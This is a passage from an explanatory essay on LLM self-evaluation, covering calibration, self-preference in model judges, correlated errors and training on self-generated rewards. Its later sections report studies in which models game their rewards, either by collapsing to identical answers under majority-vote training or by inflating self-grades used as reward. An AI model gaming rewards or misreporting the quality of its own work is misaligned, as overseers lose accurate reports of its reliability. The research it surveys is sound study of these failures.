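Their explanation is calibration. A large group of such networks is calibrated if, among all the pictures that 80% of them label "cat" and 20% label "dog", 80% really show cats, and the same holds for every other split. Two networks picked at random will disagree about one of these pictures with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. On average, a single network mislabels 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate on these pictures is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. In a calibrated group, the true label behaves like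 the vote of one more network, so on average a network disagrees with the truth as often as it disagrees with another network.

Jiang and colleagues note that the argument also covers a single calibrated model that picks its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The developer could therefore ask her model every question twice and treat the share of differing answers as its error rate. The model's agreement with itself measures its accuracy if the model is calibrated, but otherwise the estimate can be far off. A model that answers "Sydney" 90% of the time and "Canberra" 10% of the time gives two different answers in 18% of trials, but 90% of its answers are wrong.

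*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested how well this kind of consistency predicts correctness by drawing 50 answers per case on difficult science and mathematics questions. Consistency was a positive but weak predictor. It was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident.

Agreement can equal accuracy even without calibration. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four items and two uncalibrated classifiers. Both are right on one item, both are wrong on another, and each is wrong alone on one of the remaining two. They therefore agree on half the items, and each is right on half. The rule from Platanios and colleagues explains why the two figures match. For yes-or-no questions and equally accurate judges, disagreement equals error exactly when half of each judge's errors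 are shared. If two judges agree 82% of the time, treating agreement as accuracy puts their accuracy at 82%, whereas assuming independent errors puts it at 90%. The developer can't choose between these estimates without knowing how many errors the judges share.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the calibration argument is circular as a practical method. They show that the average disagreement is the error rate implied by the group's own probabilities, so the theorem amounts to the claim that a calibrated group predicts its error rate correctly. Checking whether the group is calibrated on new data requires the correct labels for that data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

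Checking calibration once and assuming that it carries over doesn't reliably avoid this problem. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on pictures from the same collection, and it was markedly worse on a collection that included pictures from another source. They also confirmed that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration was least dependable on the pictures the networks were most likely to get wrong. Their calibration measurements didn't explain why error and disagreement were related in this way.

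Jiang and colleagues accept the main point. After reading a draft of the criticism, they added a caveat that anyone who doesn't already know that calibration holds would need labelled test data to check it, which "would defeat the purpose" of using disagreement. They suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the new data resemble the training data. But the developer would need some reason to think her 1,000 questions resemble the training data, and if she labelled them to find out, she could use the labels to measure the model's accuracy directly.

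## What do experiments show about models judging their own work?

Researchers with an answer key can measure the hit rate and false-approval rate that the developer doesn't know. Without one, they can still have several models rate the same answer and check whether the model that wrote it rates it highest.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. An experiment on self-preference has to separate these explanations, for example by having different judges evaluate the same answer.

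*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, on 620 medical questions that US physicians had submitted to an online service. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing which model had written which. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the seven other models gave an answer, minus the rank its own author gave it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third, the bias is +2.

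All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Five of them show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Judge | Rival answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias | Points it gave its own answers, compared with outside judges (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
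| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The first column of figures doesn't account for the other judges' rankings, which also put Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom. It therefore doesn't show that Opus is the most biased judge or that the Qwen models are only modestly biased. Answer Rank Bias does account for those rankings, but it limits how much bias a highly ranked model can show. The published averages imply that the other judges placed Opus's answers about second, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Opus's Answer Rank Bias is lower than Sol's, but this doesn't show that Opus judges more fairly.

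Rank bias also doesn't necessarily lead to false approvals. Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than other judges did, but gave them fewer points. If a developer required at least four points for approval, Terra might approve fewer of its own answers, right or wrong, than another judge would.

Rubrics and anonymity made little difference to the bias. The judges in the main experiment scored answers on five criteria before ranking them. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. When they revealed who wrote each answer for 200 questions, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation. The whole study covered 13,760 judgments.

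Keeping the answer fixed removes differences in quality between answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with physicians' assessments. If one model correctly identifies a drug interaction that the other seven miss, it will rank its own answer higher than they do, and it will be right. A model that is wrong about the interaction will also rank its own answer higher, because the same mistake affects both its answer and its ranking. It would repeat Roxanne's error even if it didn't recognise its own writing.

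In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove writing style as well. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. People could not attribute the ingredients, which were single sentences, to any model by their wording, although each model had recognisable favourites. All ten models then scored the 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

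Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. An alternative analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges, typically around half a point. Some models may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

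This result seems to conflict with the medical study, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Medical answers contain prose and factual claims, so a judge could prefer a familiar style or repeat a factual mistake. A list of story ingredients gives the judge much less opportunity to do either.

The two studies' results conflict more directly on labels. Chae and colleagues showed judges selections that the judges had previously scored about equally, and labeled each as "your own selection" or as another language model's. Scores were 0.43 points higher under the first label than under the second, regardless of who had really made the selection, and the effect appeared in all ten judges. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores. In the medical study, however, revealing authorship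 slightly reduced self-preference. This may be because the medical judges saw model names and would have had to recognize their own, whereas "your own" needs no such step. If the label has the same effect on factual questions, which Chae and colleagues did not test, asking a model to check "your answer" would raise both its hit rate and its false-approval rate.

### Is it self-preference or poor judgement?

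A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on 16 models and nine datasets. They took questions on which a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured how strongly it preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured the judge's preference again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

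Qwen2.5-72B got 50 questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. When it had to choose between its own wrong answer and a right one, it gave its own an average probability of 62%. As a control, it also chose between other models' wrong answers and right ones, and it gave the wrong answers about 43%. Self-preference accounts for the 19-percentage-point difference. Across all 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control.

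That is reassuring for anyone worried that models recognise and favour their own work. It helps the developer much less, because an approved wrong answer misleads her whatever the reason for the approval. Even without self-preference, Qwen would have put 43% of its vote on the wrong answer.

The same control changes how to interpret an influential earlier result. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models which were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior. Both models put about half of their vote on their own inferior summaries, but 18 to 23 points more on other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5's verdicts are not ground truth either.

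A model that doesn't favor its own answers can also be a bad judge. In *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), four small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) answered 48 prompts, then scored their own and one another's answers for compliance with rules on topics such as privacy and transparency. On average, no model scored its own answers higher than the others'. Phi4-mini gave its own answers 0.895 out of 1 and the others' 0.940, while for each of the other three models the two averages differed by about 0.01 or less. These figures can't rule out self-preference because the answers differed in quality. Phi4-mini, for example, may have written the weakest answers and still scored them too generously.

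Dussert also tested the judges on 49 cases with known verdicts, each with four yes-or-no questions. The judges matched the known verdicts between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. In one format, small models tended to mark answers as compliant whether or not they contained violations, sometimes right after correctly describing the violation. A judge that approves everything shows no preference for its own answers, even though it misses every violation.

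### Can a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Many current models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but results conflict on whether this helps them find mistakes. Dussert reports that a 2025 study by Jayarao and colleagues found that this "thinking mode" made small Qwen3 judges about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with a known better one. Dussert turned it on in the smallest of those models for a compliance checklist and saw no improvement. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before voting. This reduced the judges' preference for their own answers in some cases, but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

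These experiments used small or older models. The medical study and the story experiment used much stronger ones, and Chae and colleagues set them to high reasoning effort where they could. But neither study had an answer key, so we can't tell from them how often a frontier reasoning model approves its own wrong answers.

The classic measurement dates from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues used the true-or-false prompt described earlier and called the resulting grade P(True). Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and answered trivia questions, predicted missing words, did arithmetic, solved mathematical word problems and wrote programs. The researchers could check all of this work against known answers or tests.

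With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, whether or not the answer was right. With 20 graded answers in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model then rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Its hit rate was therefore clearly higher than its false-approval rate. However, the examples came from the same tests and showed correct verdicts, so the grader was set up with help from the answer key.

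*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful grader from 2023. The developers of ChemCrow, a system that gives a language model chemistry tools, found that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones.

Correcting mistakes is even harder for a model than noticing them. In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported that prompting models to correct their own reasoning generally failed without outside feedback. This can happen even when the model is a decent grader, as with the 80% model from the previous section. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 110 wrong ones and 40 right ones. If it replaces all of these and the 40 right answers become wrong, it has to fix more than 40 of the 110 wrong ones to improve its accuracy, and it has already failed those questions once. If it accepted 90% of its right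 answers instead of 95%, it would have to fix more than 80.

A model can also change its answers too rarely or too readily. Agolli describes a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues, who inferred a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The model readily changed its answer after contrary advice when its confidence was below a certain threshold, but became sharply less likely to do so above it. Seeing its own earlier answer increased its confidence in that answer. If self-correction works in the same way, it will tend to miss confident mistakes, the ones most likely to mislead a user.

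### What can a model report about itself?

A model may grade answers badly because it has no information about whether they are right, or because it has this information but doesn't use it. Researchers can look for the information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct.

Agolli summarises a comparison of this kind by Orgad and colleagues (2025). On one model and one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74 on the measure that Phalod used, where guessing would give 0.5. Suppose the grades of correct and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the cut-off so that 95% of correct answers pass. A grader scoring 0.74 would then approve about 77% of wrong answers, and one scoring 0.85 about 57%.

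So the model's internal states contained information about errors that its verdicts did not reflect. But researchers need answers already known to be right or wrong to train a probe, so a model cannot use one to certify itself. Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes worked poorly on other sets of questions, so a developer could not train one on trivia and assume it would work for chemistry.

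Kadavath and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty when they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on predicting the missing word in a passage. Adding the missing-word task to the training raised the score on that task to 0.853.

There is some evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Agolli cites a similar result from Binder and colleagues (2025), who trained models to predict their own behaviour. These models did better than other models trained on the same behaviour, but only on simple tasks.

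Models have had limited success on more direct tests of introspection. In 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's processing and then asked the model about its own state. Agolli reports that the most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Noticing an inserted concept is a different task from noticing an error, so this figure doesn't measure how often models catch their own wrong answers. But it is a reason for caution when a model says that it has reviewed its reasoning and found no mistakes, since the statement may not describe anything that happened inside the model.

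A model's stated confidence may also have little connection to how it acts. Agolli cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which the confidence that models expressed in words did not guide their decisions about whether to answer, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough to make not answering the better choice. But another 2026 study, by Kumaran and colleagues, found evidence that internal representations of confidence drive such decisions. A developer who relies on stated confidence may therefore be using the less informative of the two signals.

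Asking a different model to confirm a model's self-report may not help. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by people and by other models. The model judges' ratings tended to agree with the self-descriptions, but the human ratings did not. With only model judges, the self-descriptions would have appeared accurate.

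### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers usually measure shared errors with a correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if the two always err together. If *n* judges' errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

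In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they gave the same wrong verdict on each of those 51 items, the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 15% of the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones, while asking one model thirty times was typically worth little more than a single estimate.

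*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but this is true of people too.

Correlations measure whether models fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Suppose a grader checks another model's answers by answering the questions itself, and gets half of the questions that model missed wrong too. It would approve about 17% of the wrong answers if both models chose at random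 among three wrong options, but about 44% if they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although 98.4% of them were answered correctly by at least one model. The best single model scored 90.5%. Comparing it with the vote is slightly unfair to voting, because a developer would need the answer key to know which model to pick.

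The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a grader from another company avoids shared errors. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different families, but Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models from different providers make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The study of numerical estimates also found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate even with those of decision models, a different kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

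Better models may make the problem worse. On RewardBench, frontier judges were more accurate than smaller open-weight models, but their remaining errors overlapped more. A more accurate grader makes fewer errors, but when the answerer is also a frontier model, its remaining wrong answers may be the ones the grader also gets wrong. On a separate set of safety comparisons, frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage, and Gemini judges shared errors about as much as the smaller models did.

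Mixing frontier and smaller judges had a larger effect on independence than mixing judges from different companies. On RewardBench, six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. On the safety comparisons, the same addition raised the figure from 1.96 to 3.11. These figures measure independence, not accuracy, so a developer would still have to check whether the extra judges are accurate enough to improve the panel's verdicts.

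## What happens when models are trained on their own grades?

The developer can't determine how accurate her model is from a high self-approval rate. If she now trains the model to get more approval, the rate will probably rise, but she won't know whether its answers have improved or its grading has become more lenient.

Suppose she starts with the 80% model, which approves 850 of its 1,000 answers, and after training it approves 920. At least three outcomes are consistent with 920 approvals.

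| | Before training | Better answers | More lenient grader | Worse answers, much more lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| False-approval rate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Total approved, per 1,000 | 850 | 920 | 920 | 920 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 89% | 97% | 84% | 53% |

The false-approval rate depends on which wrong answers the model writes as well as on the grader, so training can raise it even when the grader is frozen. Suppose a frozen grader catches most arithmetic slips but misses most invented citations. Training the model for approval will remove the slips and leave the invented citations, so the grader will approve a larger share of the remaining wrong answers.

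### Grades from written principles and from the model itself

In Bai and colleagues' constitutional training, the feedback model that applied the written principles was typically separate from the assistant and didn't change as the assistant learned. The assistant therefore couldn't make this grader more lenient, but it could still learn to write harmful replies that the grader missed. Rising scores would not reveal such replies, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants could notice them because they didn't rely on the feedback model. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that accurate rewards are harder to ensure when the same model writes and grades the replies.

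In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt and grade them. They then trained it to favour its higher-graded responses over its lower-graded ones, and repeated the process with the new model. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. The researchers also reported that the model became better at grading.

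Another language model scores the leaderboard answers, so the result doesn't depend on Llama's grades, but it isn't a comparison with ground truth. If both judges give longer answers higher scores, for instance, training could raise both sets of scores just by making the answers longer.

But *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing versions of the method perform poorly on mathematics. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the training improves the model's answers but neglects its ability to judge them. Once that ability stops improving, the model's feedback becomes less useful and it learns to exploit its own grading mistakes. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own grades, and uses the results to train it to judge better. But a misconception that affects the model's answers and grades could also affect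 how it grades those grades.

### Rewarding the majority answer

For mathematics problems, a vote among the model's own answers can replace the judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times and used the most common final answer as the label, without consulting an answer key. Attempts that matched the label received a reward of 1 and the others received 0, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded attempts more probable.

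At first, training a model on its own grades worked about as well as training it on the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained a separate version of a model on each of three collections of problems, then tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, each version was about twice as accurate as the original model. For two of the collections, this roughly matched the best result from training on correct answers. For DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually achieved.

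Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model's reward suddenly rose. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is ideal under the majority reward, because if a model always gives the same answer, that answer always matches the majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model trained by majority vote on science problems. On one problem about how to prepare a sucrose solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct result but then gave "0" as its final answer. It earned full reward both times because all its other attempts at the problem also answered 0.

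He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain what the majority reward does to the answers to a single question. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. Training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, and a number *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result of an update is a model that gives the majority answer with this probability:

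*p*′ = *p*e^(1/*β*) / (*p*e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*). Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time, and the multiplier is 2. The odds of "Sydney" rise from 1.5 to 3, or a probability of 75%. Two more such updates would raise it to 86% and then 92%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so "Canberra" would have risen just as much if it had started at 60%.

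If the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1, as He and colleagues prove. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the majority is right initially. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues observe that the correct answer is often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

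Rewarding confidence has similar effects. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it already preferred. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple reward of this kind, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Under that reward, "Sydney" at 60% always gets a higher grade than "Canberra" at 40%.

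Over longer runs, the confidence rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, since each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two rewards for low uncertainty at each word led to repetition. Models trained with majority voting or another confidence measure declined more gradually, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

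When training used only 32 or 128 problems, He and colleagues saw no collapse over 600 updates, but runs with 512 or more problems collapsed. They think a model can become more certain about a few dozen problems without changing much elsewhere.

### How can wrong votes improve a model?

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model improved on two sets of competition problems.

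TTRL, a similar majority-vote method, also did more than teach a model to repeat its votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on a standard set of 500 problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's individual attempts were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been before.

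Their explanation is that each training update combines many problems. Wrong votes on different problems, such as one in geometry and one in probability, usually push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel, while correct votes tend to push it in a common direction. In the models they measured, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. They also estimated that the first update of one run made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 problems whose majority answers were wrong.

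If each correct reward has a probability *ε* of being reversed, independently of the others, the expected update is (1 − 2*ε*) times the update from correct rewards. With *ε* at 30%, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction, which is why random errors do so little damage. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards by a rule that favoured certain response lengths, the update no longer pointed in the right direction, because the errors pushed the model the same way on every problem instead of cancelling out.

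The theory therefore predicts that majority-vote training will fail on common misconceptions. If a model always names a country's largest city as its capital, its wrong votes on Australia, Turkey and Brazil will all reinforce that mistake. Even in mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found that training on correct answers eventually gave better results than training on majority votes. They also needed the correct answers to measure whether the voting errors cancelled.

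### What if the model's grade is its reward?

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a more direct arrangement, in which a model grades its own work and receives the grade as its reward. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes instead of seeking food.

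They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

- *Control*: the model answers, and an external score is its reward.
- *Honest*: the model answers and grades itself, but the external score is still its reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model answers and grades itself, and its own grade is its reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

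On the summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other tasks.

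The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence. ROUGE, the external score for summaries, measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. But the same limitation applies to both conditions, so it doesn't explain why inflation was so much higher when the grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy in a simple model of the Selfgrade condition. A top grade earns a reward of 1 whatever the answer. An honest grade earns less on average if the answers are imperfect. The experiment shows that training can find this strategy, though the proof doesn't show that it will. A model that gives every answer the top grade has a hit rate and a false-approval rate of 1, like Roxanne.

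A model can inflate its grades without its answers getting worse. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so good answers don't guarantee that the grades are informative. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. They also suggest, but did not test, that a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it understood that they influence decisions about its deployment.

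Self-grading can work better when answers are easy to check. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. Checking an answer required only simple arithmetic. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 updates, then partly recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

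### Should a self-assessment overrule the agent?

A developer might try to avoid inflated grades by rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and its assessments of them agree. Agolli argues that this can also damage a model, as can a rule that always favors the assessment when the two disagree.

In his central example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error in this one. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, yet keeps its conclusion. It now holds a belief that it also believes is unjustified, a condition philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

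Agolli considers three ways to remove the conflict. A *veto* makes the agent drop any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. An *echo* makes the self-assessment approve whatever conclusions the agent keeps. An *agreement objective* rewards the agent during training whenever its conclusions and self-assessment match, and either a veto or an echo would satisfy it.

The veto seems sensible if the warnings are usually right. Suppose an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 rest on faulty reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. It gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a faulty conclusion, and scores nothing for giving one up. Keeping them all would score −800 and giving them all up would score 0, so an agent with no other information should obey every warning.

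But suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the faulty ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 faulty ones, for a score of 50. The self-assessment can't use this signal, but it can use a different clue, such as the result of an imperfect check. Agolli supposes that the cases divide as follows.

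| | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps, assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps, assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent gives up, assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Agent gives up, assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But giving it a veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the assessment rejects, and the assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. An assessment can be right 92% of the time overall and still usually be wrong when it overrules the agent, because those cases are not a random sample.

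The rejections still help the agent decide which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to other investigators, with the same points at stake, and loses 0.2 points for each conclusion it checks before reporting. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, but checking them and reporting only the sound ones would earn 36.8. The 39 conclusions that the assessment approves are nearly all sound, so checking them would lose more points than it saved.

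Agolli then argues that conflict between an agent and its self-assessment doesn't show which of them needs correcting. He imagines two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In the first group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so a veto would lower the score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 are sound, so a veto would raise the score from −50 to 0. An echo would make the self-assessment more accurate in the first group and less accurate in the second. Yet both groups have the same amount of conflict, and an echo would produce perfect agreement in both. More agreement can therefore mean that training has repaired the agent or made it worse.

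Agolli rejects reasoning like Roxanne's, even if agents may keep conclusions despite warnings. In such reasoning, an agent argues that its conclusion is true, so the warning was misleading, and repeats this until it has a long record of misleading warnings. Agolli does accept a record that someone has checked against the facts. Suppose people investigate the 140 conclusions that the agent kept and find that 95, or 68%, rest on sound reasoning. If the agent then keeps a similar conclusion after a warning, that is evidence for that conclusion. This isn't bootstrapping, because the 68% comes from the investigation and not from the agent's disputed conclusions.

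Agolli stipulated the numbers in his example, and he acknowledges that no current system is known to fit it. Studies have found internal signals related to whether a model's answers are correct, but his example needs a signal of whether its reasoning is sound. These differ because a model can reason badly and still reach a true conclusion. No study has shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. The example shows that a veto can do harm, but not how often it would.

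### How could a developer tell that the training had worked?

Majority-vote training is circular because the model supplies the labels for its own answers, yet it doubled accuracy in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues. This is possible because training can work whenever the rewards push the model in the right direction often enough, even if nobody can show that they do. Claiming that it worked still requires evidence. The model's rewards were poor evidence here, since in the DAPO run the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed.

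A small answer key would have revealed the problem. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. The resulting model performed close to its best on the other tests. Correct answers can also improve the training itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that using them to discount wrong votes substantially reduced collapse.

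Shafayat and colleagues also found ways to delay or avoid collapse without using correct answers. One was to take all the labels from the original model's majority votes, so the labels couldn't change during training. Another was to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model's votes were most consistent. But they still needed correct answers to find out that these methods worked.

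He and colleagues propose predicting how much a model would gain from training on correct answers from the number of updates it goes through before it collapses. This test requires an answer key, although they say it needs no ground truth. They define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the model's rewards are accurate, and they measure that accuracy against the correct answers.

An answer key used before training isn't enough either. Suppose the developer had measured her grader's hit rate as 0.95 and its false-approval rate as 0.45. From those rates and the 920 approvals after training, she would calculate that 94% of the answers were correct. That figure would be right if only the answers had changed. If the grader had become more lenient, the true figure could be 80% or 50%, so she would have to measure both rates again on the trained model's answers.

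## Which self-evaluation methods avoid the error?

Roxanne's log took its fuel levels from the gauge and could never have provided evidence against it. A developer can check any method of evaluating a model for the same two faults. She should also ask whether anyone has measured the grader's hit rate and false-approval rate, because without those rates she can't tell how much evidence an approval provides.

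The table shows how good each method is, on its own, as evidence that a model is reliable. A check "could go against the model" only if an unreliable model is noticeably more likely to fail it than a reliable one.

| Method | Could it go against the model? | Is the standard independent of the model? | Does it measure the grader's error rates? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading one's own answer | Sometimes | No | No | Repeats the error |
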